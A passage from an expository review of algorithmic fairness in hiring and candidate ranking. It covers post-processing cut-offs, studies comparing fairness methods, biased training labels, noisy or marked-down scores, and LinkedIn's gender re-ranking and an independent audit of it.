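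A criterion that doesn't depend on the contents of applications can also miss differences that matter to people. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders. One lender's score partly uses the language spoken at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals the borrower's group. The other's uses income, which directly affects repayment. They choose the numbers so that groups, scores and repayments follow exactly the same pattern for both lenders. Any criterion based only on these three things must give both lenders the same result, and cut-offs would correct both scores in the same way, although many people would object only to the use of language.

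### When the score isn't good enough

No real score is the best possible estimate, but a score that comes close loses little. Hardt and colleagues compare the two scores by the share of people above each cut-off, separately for each group and for qualified and unqualified people. If $d$ is the largest difference they find, then cut-offs on the real score can meet equalized odds with

$$\text{expected cost} \le \text{lowest possible cost} + 2\sqrt{2}\,d.$$

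If the shares never differ by more than one percentage point and loss is measured by the error rate, the loss is at most 2.8 points. This bound holds even if the two scores disagree about individuals, as long as the shares stay close. But an employer can't calculate $d$, because nobody has the best possible score to compare with.

Cut-offs can be useless when the score is far from the best possible one. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, shown here with round numbers. Half of a pool is qualified. Men make up 95% of the qualified people and 5% of the unqualified ones. A skills test is right for 90% of people, whatever their sex. A model trained to make the fewest yes-or-no errors will not use the test. It will accept every man and reject every woman, because that is wrong only 5% of the time.

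The model now gives every man the same output and every woman the same output. To meet equalized odds, the employer has to select men and women at the same rate without knowing anything else about them, so half of its decisions will be wrong. Using the test alone would have met equalized odds with a 10% error rate.

The problem disappears if the model reports probabilities. Men who pass the test then get a score of 0.99, men who fail get 0.68, women who pass get 0.32 and women who fail get 0.01. Cut-offs of 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women select exactly the people who passed. An employer that plans to adjust a vendor's output therefore has good reason to insist on scores, since a pass-or-fail flag may lack the information needed for the adjustment.

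Adjusting the output isn't always enough, though, even when the model gives probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues also consider models that can use only a few features. If the model in this example can use just one, it uses sex and scores every man 0.95 and every woman 0.05. Everyone of the same sex gets the same score, so a cut-off again can't distinguish between them. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, developers have to take fairness into account during training.

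The woman whom the old model ranked 30th because of a career gap is a milder case. If the gap doesn't affect how well she would do the job, her score isn't the best possible estimate. If the records wrongly show that people with gaps do worse, even a model that fit those records perfectly would score her too low.

### A test with 11,000 models

Woodworth and colleagues showed that cut-offs can fail badly, but not how often they do. To find out, Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models on six datasets with up to 2.3 million records. Five datasets came from the American Community Survey, with outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance, and the sixth came from a survey of medical spending. They used each of the first five twice, once with four racial groups and once with two, which made 11 tasks including the medical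 one.

Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods on each task. Four were ordinary models: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 paired one of these models with one of five fairness methods. Two of the five, including LFR (the method based on prototypes), change the data, and the other three change the training. They trained 50 versions of each method with different settings, so that a poor choice of settings wouldn't put any method at a disadvantage.

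Earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers often tested a new fairness method on a stronger underlying model than the one whose cut-offs they adjusted. They also made the cut-offs equalise error rates exactly across groups, while the new method could leave a gap. Suppose one model is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 percentage points, and another is 78% accurate with a gap of 5. You can't tell from these figures which model produces better scores.

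Cruz and Hardt's solution, "unprocessing", makes such models comparable:

1. Take any trained model, including one trained to be fair.
2. Choose the cut-off for each group that makes the model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness.
3. Compare all the models on this accuracy and keep the best one.
4. Set new cut-offs on the best model's scores for each permitted gap in error rates, from zero upwards.
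5. Compare the results with all the original models on data that played no part in these choices.

On every task and at every permitted gap, adjusting the cut-offs on the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. LFR could make error rates nearly equal, but with a large loss of accuracy. The methods that constrain training did better, and the best came close to matching the adjusted cut-offs.

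Fairness training can still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing had gone through a fairness method. Two had used a method that removes correlations between race and the other features, and one had used a constrained training method. In those cases the best procedure combined de-biasing and cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt infer that the fairness methods had helped by finding more accurate scores. Extra computing may be part of the reason, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. An employer choosing a model to adjust could therefore include fairness-trained models among the candidates and pick the most accurate after unprocessing.

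The study is strong evidence for the kind of problem it covers. But it measured only gaps in error rates between racial groups, and it treated the survey answers as correct. None of its tasks had a fixed number of places or used text or images. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting on tabular data probably gets close to the best possible score, which would explain why they never found a case like Woodworth and colleagues' example. A model that reads résumés may not get as close.

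### Newer results, including text

In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, pursuing accuracy and fairness separately worked at least as well as pursuing them together. Many researchers still expect training-time methods to do best. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, says these methods typically give the best trade-off, for the plausible reason that they pursue both goals together.

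Two other papers suggest that the stage at which one intervenes matters less than it seems. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits standard training-time methods into two steps. The first optimizes only for accuracy, and the second uses only the finished model's predictions and the fairness constraint. Applying the second step after training gave almost exactly the same results as the original methods. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed one method for each stage and proved that both approach the same optimal trade-off as the amount of data grows.

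Zhang and colleagues' methods don't need to know a new applicant's group, which is useful where discrimination law rules out group-specific cut-offs. Under demographic parity, with two groups and a yes-or-no decision, their best rule simplifies to selecting applicant $x$ if

$$s(x) + c \cdot \Pr(\text{woman} \mid x) \ge t,$$

where $s(x)$ is the estimated chance that the applicant is qualified, $t$ is one cut-off for everyone, and $c$ sets the size of the adjustment. The employer now needs a second model that guesses sex from the application. If $c$ is 0.1, a woman whose application looks 90% likely to be a woman's gains 0.09, while a woman whose application looks 50% likely gains only 0.05. So without access to group membership, the best rule no longer keeps the original order among women, and it rewards proxies.

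*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested methods at all three stages on artificial data, generated by a privacy method that deliberately adds noise. The noise makes good scores harder to learn, so this is a harder test for cut-offs than large, clean census files. Across four datasets and three kinds of model, output methods still tended to give the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy. One of the best was reject option classification, which changes decisions near the cut-off, where the model is least certain, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Reweighing also reduced disparities reliably but often lost accuracy. Training-time methods kept accuracy high but narrowed the gaps less. Which methods did best varied with the fairness measure and the amount of noise.

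In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) ran the test closest to résumé screening. They wanted fair decisions from language models that users can't retrain or inspect, such as GPT-4o. Their method prompts the model for the probabilities that a person has the outcome and belongs to each group, corrects those probabilities using labelled examples, and trains a small, fair classifier on them. They tried it with four language models on three tabular datasets and two text datasets, one of which involves predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

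Three of the language models were open, so Xian and colleagues could also train fair classifiers on the models' internal representations. The classifiers that used only the output probabilities did better, especially with few training examples. This suggests that a language model's outputs can contain enough information for a fair decision on text. The experiment isn't a direct replication of Cruz and Hardt, however, because two of the three algorithms that Xian and colleagues applied to the outputs were training-time methods, and the alternative they tested on text was a small classifier on top of the language model, not a retrained language model.

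### Cut-offs on new applicants

The optimality proof assumes that the employer knows how scores and qualifications are distributed in each group, but in practice the employer has to estimate this from past cases. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a popular tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, on new records in areas including lending, criminal justice and education.

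Narla measured the largest difference in selection rates between any two groups, before and after setting cut-offs for demographic parity. The original gap was above 20 percentage points in 14 model-dataset pairs, and the cut-offs reduced it in nine of the 14. The gap was below five points in four pairs, and the cut-offs increased it in three of the four.

The five failures among the large gaps came from problems of measurement or set-up. In four, the result depended on tiny groups. The criminal justice test data, for instance, had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could move the Native American selection rate from 0% to 100%. Counting only groups with at least 30 test records reversed all four results. In the fifth, Narla had chosen the cut-offs on the same records used to train the model, a random forest. The model had memorised those records,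 so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores on new people. Choosing the cut-offs on separate records fixed this.

| Data and model | Gap before and after, first measurement | Check | Gap before and after, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice, logistic regression | 55 → 71 points | Groups of 30 or more | 39 → 19 points |
| Criminal justice, random forest | 57 → 71 points | Groups of 30 or more | 20 → 16 points |
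| Income, logistic regression | 30 → 35 points | Groups of 30 or more | 30 → 11 points |
| Income, gradient boosting | 30 → 37 points | Groups of 30 or more | 30 → 8 points |
| Education, random forest | 24 → 36 points | Separate records for cut-offs | 24 → 1 point |

The count of 14 is also slightly inflated because two of the evaluations used the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves six successes in 11 cases or seven in 12, depending on which version one keeps. With the minimum group size, there are 10 successes in 11 cases or 11 in 12.

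There is little evidence that cut-offs harm models that are already nearly fair. One of the three increases was from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two came from farm loans, where the groups were types of business, and the larger was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Errors in estimating the cut-offs could still plausibly outweigh a very small gap, so an employer should measure the gap before trying to correct it.

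A smaller gap between groups can also hide a large change in decisions. On consumer loans, gradient boosting originally predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% in every income group, so far more people would have been refused, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. Part of this increase came from the tool's settings, because Narla had it maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the fairness constraint.

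Cut-offs for equal opportunity always depend on past records, even when the employer can see the whole applicant pool. If those records contain only 20 qualified women and the model selected a quarter of them, the standard error of that rate is about ten percentage points. Two cut-offs that look equally fair on such records could give quite different results next year.

### Combining interventions

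If fairness training sometimes produces better scores and cut-offs make the best use of them, combining the two seems sensible. Woodworth and colleagues proposed this in 2017. They split the training data in half, train a model under an approximate fairness constraint on one half, and use the other half to correct the remaining unfairness. They proved that with limited data this is close to the best any method can do, and that constrained training alone can do worse. However, finding the best constrained yes-or-no model is computationally intractable in general, so developers have to use approximations.

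Early experiments with combining interventions had mixed results. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested nine interventions alone and in 50 combinations on four standard datasets, using logistic regression. Two interventions usually gave fairer results than one, but one did better in 44% of comparisons. Adding a third was as likely to make fairness worse as better, and in 75% of comparisons it lowered accuracy or a related measure of predictive performance.

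Some of the extra fairness came from making more mistakes. On one income dataset, Ghai and colleagues looked at 13 interventions and combinations that narrowed the gap in miss rates between men and women. Ten of them raised the miss rate for at least one sex. Using three interventions also raised the overall share of favourable decisions by seven percentage points on average. An employer with only 20 places can't accept a larger share of its applicants, so these results may overstate how well the combinations would work in hiring.

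Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested nine combinations on seven datasets and found that none worked best everywhere. The value of a second step depended on how unfair the model still was, measured by the ratio of the disadvantaged group's selection rate to the other group's. When the original ratio was below 0.6 and changing the data left it below 0.8, adding reject option classification raised it every time. When changing the data had already brought the ratio close to 1, a further step often pushed it well past 1, so that the model now favoured the originally disadvantaged group.

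Neither study used unprocessing, so a combination that looked fairer may have had better scores or may just have given up more accuracy. A developer can find out which by unprocessing the model before and after adding a fairness method. If the scores haven't become more accurate, cut-offs on the original model would probably have done as well.

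## When records or scores understate one group

In the employer's records, 60 of the 120 men and 20 of the 80 women are qualified. Suppose 40 women are actually qualified and the records missed half of them. If everyone on the shortlist of 15 men and 5 women is qualified, it includes 25% of the qualified men but only 12.5% of the qualified women. Equal opportunity would require 12 men and 8 women, which is 20% of the qualified applicants in each group. That shortlist would also meet demographic parity, because it includes 10% of all the men and 10% of all the women.

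An auditor who has only the records may still find 25% for both sexes and approve the original list. An unfair list can meet a fairness criterion if the criterion is computed from biased records. The argument that adjusting the output is enough doesn't apply here, because it assumed correct records.

Wrong records are one possible explanation for the list of 15 men and 5 women. The model may also take points off women's scores, or its scores may be noisier for one sex. Or the records may be right, and the difference in qualifications may come from something that happened long before anyone applied. These causes need different repairs, and the shortlist alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

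### Records that miss qualified people

An audit can miss the error, depending on which qualified women the records missed. Suppose supervisors underrated women with career gaps, and the model learned to do the same. All five women on the shortlist then come from the 20 recorded as qualified, so the audit finds the same 25% shortlisting rate as for men.

If the records missed women at random, the model couldn't learn which women they missed. Of five qualified women on the shortlist, only 2.5 on average would be recorded as qualified. The audit would find 2.5 of 20, or 12.5%, which is the true figure, and the list would fail.

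Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove this in general in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* When records miss a group's qualified members at random and contain no other errors, the group's true positive rate is the same on the records as in reality. An employer can therefore set cut-offs that equalise the measured rates without knowing whether the records are biased. If the people it selects are in fact qualified, it will select 12 men and 8 women when the records miss half the qualified women at random, and 15 men and 5 women when the records are right. If it instead copies a target distribution from the recorded numbers of qualified people, it will select 15 men and 5 women in both cases.

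Such a constraint can also make a model more accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) assumes that the best possible yes-or-no rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about a random fraction $\eta$ of people in each. It also assumes that the records wrongly label a fraction $\nu$ of the qualified women as unqualified. If $\eta$ is 10% and $\nu$ is 50%, then 90% of the women whom the best rule would accept are qualified, but only 45% are recorded as qualified. A model that minimises errors on the records will therefore reject every woman.

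Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that accepts no qualified women may not accept any qualified men either, and the records are right about the men. Rejecting all the men costs more than the model appears to save on women, provided that women's share of the data, $r$, isn't too large and the best rule is accurate enough. When missed women are the only problem, Blum and Stangl's condition simplifies to

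$$2r\nu(1-\eta) < 1-2\eta.$$

If 40% of the candidates are women and the records miss half of the qualified women, this condition holds whenever $\eta$ is below 37.5%. The most accurate model on the records that satisfies equal opportunity is then also the most accurate in reality. Sharma and Deshpande show that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

Reweighing works here too. The recorded ratio of qualified to unqualified is 60 to 60 for men and 20 to 60 for women, so the developer counts each recorded qualified woman three times. But this works only when the recorded base rates differ. If the data also lack many of the unqualified women, the two errors can cancel, leaving no difference for reweighing to correct. Requiring equal opportunity can still recover the best rule in that case.

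Equalized odds doesn't work with wrong labels. When the correct rule selects qualified women who are labeled unqualified, they count as false positives, so the rule appears to have too many false positives among women. Blum and Stangl also rule out demographic parity, but their worked counterexample uses data that leaves out some qualified women entirely. Sharma and Deshpande derive an exact condition for demographic parity, and with wrong labels alone it reduces to the inequality above. That makes sense because a wrong label doesn't change how many women are in the data.

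These theorems assume unlimited data, equal true base rates and no fixed number of places. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much the first two assumptions matter. They simulated data that lacked some qualified members of a minority and trained a simple seven-parameter model under equalized odds. The model agreed with the best rule on 84% of new cases when trained on 300 examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better if a fifth or less of the qualified minority members were missing.

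Unequal base rates did more damage. When the best rule accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model matched it on only 42% of minority cases, fewer than a coin flip would. Cut-offs set after training performed much like constrained training when the theory's conditions held, but constrained training came closer to the best rule when a feature was often missing for the minority.

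Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, added 110 different patterns of bias to the training data of four real datasets and a synthetic one. They trained nine fairness methods on the biased data and tested them on unaltered records. Many became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and plain logistic regression was often fairer. Reweighing, an adaptive version of it, and a constrained training method called exponentiated gradient stayed stable. All of the added bias affected people at random within a group, so the study doesn't cover the career gaps.

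### A misleading result on real job applications

Real hiring records don't show which qualified applicants employers missed. Audit studies can partly fill in this information. Researchers send employers invented applications of comparable quality that differ in a protected attribute, so any gap in callbacks (invitations to interview) measures discrimination. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an earlier audit study that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 American job openings. Applicants aged about 30 got callbacks 19% of the time, compared with 14% for those aged about 50 or 65.

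Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as an employer might when automating its past decisions. They then tried a common fix, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. To test each model, they treated applicants with the top 16% of scores as selected and compared false positive rates.

Judged by the recorded callbacks, the fix seemed to overcorrect. The random forest's false positive rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants before treatment and 3.1 points higher for older applicants after it. The researchers then repaired the test labels. They estimated how much being young had raised each applicant's chance of a callback, and used the estimates to switch labels in pairs, taking a callback from a younger applicant and giving one to an older applicant, until the rates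 matched. Judged by the repaired labels, the treated random forest still favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network given the same treatment favoured them by 9.5. The paper's abstract reports the second figure as a disparity of about 10%.

Deleting records had equalised the rates, but the models still learned from the wrong labels that remained. Also repairing the training labels cut the random forest's gap to 1.7 points but made its ranking of applicants slightly worse.

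The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. An audit study can show how many callbacks older applicants lost because of their age, but not which applicants lost them, so Sariola and colleagues estimated that statistically. Their published algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age seems to have mattered least, but the paper's text describes the opposite, so there may be a misprint.

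The study didn't test output constraints. Since the two age groups were equally qualified by design, equal selection rates would have been a suitable target and wouldn't have required repaired labels.

### Scores that the model marks down

When records miss a random half of the qualified women, a model that fits those records perfectly gives each woman half her true chance of being qualified. A woman whose true chance is 0.8 scores 0.4. The order among women is still right, so halving the cut-off for women corrects the error completely, just as a lower cut-off corrects a constant deduction. If the records miss qualified women with career gaps, the order among women is wrong, and the employer has to correct the labels or change how the model uses gaps.

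An employer that suspects a markdown usually doesn't know its size, but it doesn't need to if ability has the same distribution among men and women. Selecting the top 10% of each sex then gives roughly the best 20 people, whatever the factor. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies a weaker remedy, the Rooney Rule, which reserves a single place. It is named after the National Football League's 2002 requirement that teams interview at least one minority candidate for head coach.

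In this model, a few people are far better than the rest, and the chance that someone's ability exceeds $t$ is $t^{-(1+\delta)}$. The employer sees men's ability correctly but divides women's by $\beta$, then picks the top $k$ candidates. If no woman makes the list, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked man on it with the best woman. Her ability may equal or exceed his even though her marked-down score is lower.

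Whether the swap raises quality on average depends on $\beta$, $\delta$, $k$ and the number of women per man, $\alpha$. For two finalists, $\delta = 1$ and the example's two women for every three men, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula gives a break-even $\beta$ of about 2.25. With a smaller markdown, the rule lowers the expected quality of the finalists. The threshold is high because the absence of a woman from the top two is itself some evidence that this pool has no outstanding woman. With five finalists from a large pool, the threshold falls to about 1.3. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule helps with $k$ finalists in a large pool, it also helps with $k+1$.

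The extreme case is an employer who ranks every man above every woman. The rule then swaps the second-best man for the best woman, which raises expected quality if and only if

$$\alpha > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 1$, this means more than one woman for every four men. The right-hand side never exceeds 0.37, so in the example's pool the rule would always help.

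If ability has a ceiling, the rule raises expected quality even when the markdown is small, provided there are two finalists and a sufficiently large pool with equal numbers of men and women. In such a pool, the best men are all close to the ceiling and the markdown keeps every woman ranked below them, so the choice is again between the second-best man and the best woman.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also show how to estimate $\beta$ from past hires. If 20 vacancies with pools like this one went to 15 men and 5 women, the estimate of $\beta$ for $\delta = 1$ is 1.41. But the estimate is based on the assumption that men and women are equally able, so the whole shortfall counts as bias. An employer therefore can't use it to show that the bias exists.

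### Scores that are noisier for one group

Scores can be right on average for both sexes and still produce the list of 15 men and 5 women. Suppose true quality has the same normal distribution for men and women, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores add random error with a standard deviation of 1.1 for men and 0.5 for women. This spreads men's scores more widely, so more men reach the top of the ranking.

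| Selection rule | Men | Women | Average true quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 15 | 5 | 1.27 |
| Demographic parity | 12 | 8 | 1.34 |
| Highest scores after discounting for noise | 9 | 11 | 1.36 |

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that the second row always beats the first in this model. Luck contributes more to a very high score when the scores are noisy, so the weakest men on the list are worse than their scores suggest. A four-fifths rule never lowers expected quality either, but it improves it less than full parity does.

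The result holds only if the employer takes every score at face value. An employer that knows how noisy the scores are can do better by pulling the noisier ones towards the average, as in the third row. Imposing parity on that employer would lower quality. A score that is already a good estimate of the chance of being qualified includes this adjustment.

The result can also fail when interviews reveal true quality before the final choice. Parity then helps if the shortlist is very long or only slightly longer than the number of jobs, but it can do some harm at lengths in between. This is probably because noisy scores hide some excellent candidates whom an interview would reveal.

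Women's scores may be noisier than men's, for instance if the employer has little experience judging women in the role. Ranking by score would then over-represent women on a short list, and requiring parity would reduce their number.

Noise also means that small differences in score aren't reliable. Banding is a method that treats two scores as tied unless they differ by more than a set margin. The usual margin is

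$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM},$$

where SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical size of the random error in one person's score. If it is 3 points, the margin is 8.3. Moving from 15 men and 5 women to 12 and 8 replaces men who scored at most 74 with women who scored at least 68, so every swap is between people whom the scores can't reliably separate.

Ties of this kind don't carry over from one pair to the next. A score of 80 ties with 74, and 74 ties with 68, but 80 beats 68. A partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked, can represent this. *Don’t let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) proposes partial orders for screening with biased scores. In its example, an employer can rank a white man who scored 90 above another who scored 83, but may have no sound way to compare him with a Latina woman who scored 85.

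That example assumes the same bias for everyone in a group. Salem and colleagues find this too coarse, since a Latina applicant from a poor family may face obstacles that another Latina applicant doesn't. They prefer to model the uncertainty in each person's evaluation. With either approach, the employer still needs a way to choose among tied candidates, such as a lottery or a further test. Banding also can't correct a bias that lowers scores by more than the margin.

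### Real differences and overcorrection

If the records are right and only 20 women are qualified, the cause may be schooling, access to training or earlier jobs. But it can be hard to tell whether a gap reflects a real difference in qualifications or a flawed measure. Salem and colleagues cite SAT reading scores from 2015 that averaged 433 for students with family incomes below $20,000 and 570 for those above $200,000. The test probably understates what poorer students can do, and they probably also had worse preparation, which would affect their work too.

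Where the difference between groups is real, neither constraining the ranking nor de-biasing the model makes the scores more accurate. Training or different job requirements could narrow the difference. An employer can still impose parity, and *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups* (2022) describes a hiring policy that achieves it on law-school data with large recorded differences between racial groups. But imposing parity is a decision about who should bear the burden of earlier disadvantage, and the employer should defend it on those grounds.

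The main objection to constraints is that they overcorrect when the assumed bias is absent. In the example, the error is equally large in either direction. If 40 women are qualified, keeping 15 men and 5 women gives a qualified man twice a qualified woman's chance of selection. If only 20 women are qualified, moving to 12 men and 8 women gives a qualified woman twice a qualified man's chance. Keeping the model's list therefore also relies on an assumption about how many women are qualified.

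A constraint can hurt the group it is meant to help. In hiring simulations, *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) found that demographic parity reduced the share of women among those hired, because women in the data were already shortlisted at higher rates than men. Requiring a minimum number of women would have avoided this, because a minimum has no effect when women already exceed it.

### Evidence that could tell the cases apart

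| Cause | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Records miss qualified women at random | Blind re-rating of past applicants finds missed women with no common feature | Equal opportunity measured on the records, or reweighing |
| Records miss particular women | The missed women share a feature, such as a career gap | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Model marks all women down alike | Women do better than men with the same score | A lower cut-off for women |
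| Men's scores are noisier | Scoring the same people twice gives larger differences for men | Discount noisy scores, or demographic parity |
| Real difference in qualifications | Re-rating confirms the records, and men and women with the same score do equally well | Training or changed requirements, with parity as a policy choice |

Comparing the performance of men and women with the same score requires an unbiased measure of performance, and supervisors' ratings may be biased. Shortlisting a few low scorers at random would extend the comparison to people the model normally rejects, but with 20 shortlist places per vacancy, the evidence would accumulate slowly. Audit studies are quicker, but they measure how employers treat equally qualified applicants, not how many of the real applicants are qualified.

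The employer in the example could find out fairly cheaply whether the records understate women's qualifications by giving a blind work-sample test to 30 men and 30 women recorded as unqualified. If the records missed half of the qualified women, about 10 of the 30 women and almost none of the men should pass. If the records are right, almost nobody in either group should pass.

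## Evidence from hiring

A recruiter and then a manager choose from the list the system produces. A fairness intervention can therefore work as designed and still have little effect on who gets the job.

### LinkedIn's test of re-ranking

LinkedIn Recruiter lets recruiters search the site's members and send them messages. For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn re-ranked the search results for a random half of several hundred thousand users. It used DetGreedy, which keeps each gender close to its target share at every position. The other half saw the model's own order, which favoured candidates likely to lead to a successful hire. The target for each search was the gender mix of everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. Geyik and colleagues reported the results:

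| Measure | Model's order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent | Baseline | Within 1%, no significant change |
| Messages accepted | Baseline | Within 1%, no significant change |

A search counts as representative if neither gender falls below its minimum at any position. MinSkew@100 is the skew of the worse-off gender in the first 100 results. In a typical search, that gender had about 77% of its target share under the model's order and 99% after re-ranking. The share of representative searches reached only 95%, possibly because some searches ran out of women or men. After the test, LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

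According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), the company's matching algorithms ranked candidates partly by a prediction of how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. This favoured men, who often pursue new jobs more aggressively. LinkedIn could also have tried to de-bias the model by dropping that prediction from the score, but recruiters would probably have written to more people who never replied.

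Geyik and colleagues give practical reasons for changing the list instead. A separate re-ranking step keeps working as LinkedIn's models change. The site also edits the results after scoring, for example by removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, so only a rule applied at the end controls what the recruiter sees. They also found it harder to eliminate bias in the data or in training, partly because of proxies for gender. They still consider such work worthwhile, and describe re-ranking as a "fail-safe" that complements it.

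They also say they chose a strict target over a statistical test like FA\*IR's because it is easier to explain and recruiters see consistent figures. A recruiter who learns that 40% of a talent pool are women then sees the same share among the top results.

LinkedIn later set separate fairness criteria for its models and its products, as described in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023). Under this policy, a model that allocates something scarce, such as a place near the top of a recruiter's search, should satisfy predictive parity, meaning that men and women with the same score do equally well. LinkedIn treats representation in the results as a product decision, and re-ranking is one way to change it.

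LinkedIn's policy separates the two because engineers working on a model often lack the context to decide how far a product should correct for social disadvantage. A correction inside the model could also become outdated as the model or the law changes. If a model fails predictive parity, LinkedIn first looks for a fix that doesn't use gender, such as improving the training data or adding a missing feature. If that isn't enough, it considers adjusting scores by group, generally after training, when the effect of the adjustment is easier to see.

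Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that predictive parity can preserve the status quo. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model has little evidence that any of them are qualified and scores them low. They suggest using a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show recruiters candidates who may be qualified but on whom the model has little data, and training the model on the results. A platform with hundreds of thousands of recruiters could learn from this much faster than a single employer.

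The 2018 test is good evidence that re-ranking balanced the lists without reducing recruiters' activity or candidates' replies. It didn't measure hires, so we don't know whether more women got jobs. The reported totals also don't show how many messages went to women. Recruiters may have written to more women and fewer men, or they may have skipped the women re-ranking had moved up and contacted the same people as before.

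### An independent audit

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) examined LinkedIn's candidate rankings without the company's permission or knowledge. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, and ran 78 different searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025. Forty searches used general job titles such as "civil engineer", and the rest combined skills and experience as a real recruiter might. The audit covered about 26,000 candidates, whose gender the researchers inferred mainly from first names. Two of the researchers also labelled 5,700 profiles by hand and agreed with 95% of the automatic labels.

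The average MinSkew was −0.360 in the first 25 results and −0.213 in the first 100, so the worse-off gender had roughly 70% and 81% of its share. Both figures are significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported. Women were under-represented near the top in most of the detailed searches. Among the general job titles, searches for software developers and construction managers under-represented women, while those for human resources managers and interior designers under-represented men.

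Comparing these figures with −0.011 exaggerates the bias. MinSkew always reports the worse-off gender, so chance differences in either direction make it negative. In a large pool with 30% women, a purely random order would have an average MinSkew@100 of about −0.09. Wrong gender labels and missing profiles can lower it further. The audit also reports the average skew for each gender separately, along with the same figures for randomly ordered lists:

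| Ranking | Women, first 25 | Men, first 25 | Women, first 100 | Men, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed searches | −0.144 | 0.040 | −0.090 | 0.002 |
| General job titles | −0.253 | 0.012 | −0.104 | −0.046 |
| Random order | −0.105 | −0.064 | −0.072 | −0.037 |

In the first 25 results, which fill the first page, women did worse than they would have in a random order and men did better. In the first 100, the women's figures were close to those for a random order. The audit therefore gives reasonable evidence that women were at a disadvantage on the first page, but much weaker evidence of a disadvantage further down.

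Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still applies some kind of demographic adjustment, because the imbalance is smaller further down the list. But the imbalance would shrink even without adjustment, since the make-up of a longer list approaches that of the whole pool. In six of the eight searches with the most complete data, the first 100 results made up more than half of all the candidates.

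If DetGreedy were working on the same pool and gender labels as the audit, the number of women would never fall short of the target by a whole person. With a target of 30%, the first 25 places would include at least seven women, and the skew would be no lower than −0.07. The researchers allowed for the fact that a list can't include a fraction of a person, and still found women under-represented near the top. LinkedIn may have stopped using DetGreedy, may not apply it in Recruiter Lite, or may use different labels and a wider pool. In its 2023 policy, LinkedIn still treats re-ranking as a legitimate product measure, but this doesn't show what the current system does.

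The audit found no consistent pattern by race. Its race labels were much less reliable, matching human judgements only 72% of the time even with just two categories, White and other. LinkedIn's 2018 test covered only gender, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

The audit also found that women's places near the top were less stable than men's. When the researchers repeated searches on later days, women from the original top 25 were about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of it. The difference was about four points for the top 50 and zero for the top 100. A rule on the number of women in each ranking wouldn't prevent this, because different women could fill the places each day. Some candidates may have dropped out because they had found jobs.

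Recruiter Lite hides the details of people outside the account holder's extended network, and it shows at most 1,000 candidates per search. The researchers avoided opening profiles or contacting anyone, so they didn't observe how rankings adapt to a recruiter's activity. Their results may differ from what a large employer sees in the full product.

### Who employers choose from a fairer list

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether re-ranking affects whom people choose. They recruited 1,079 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each to act as an employer choosing workers for three types of job: shopping, event staffing and help with moving house.

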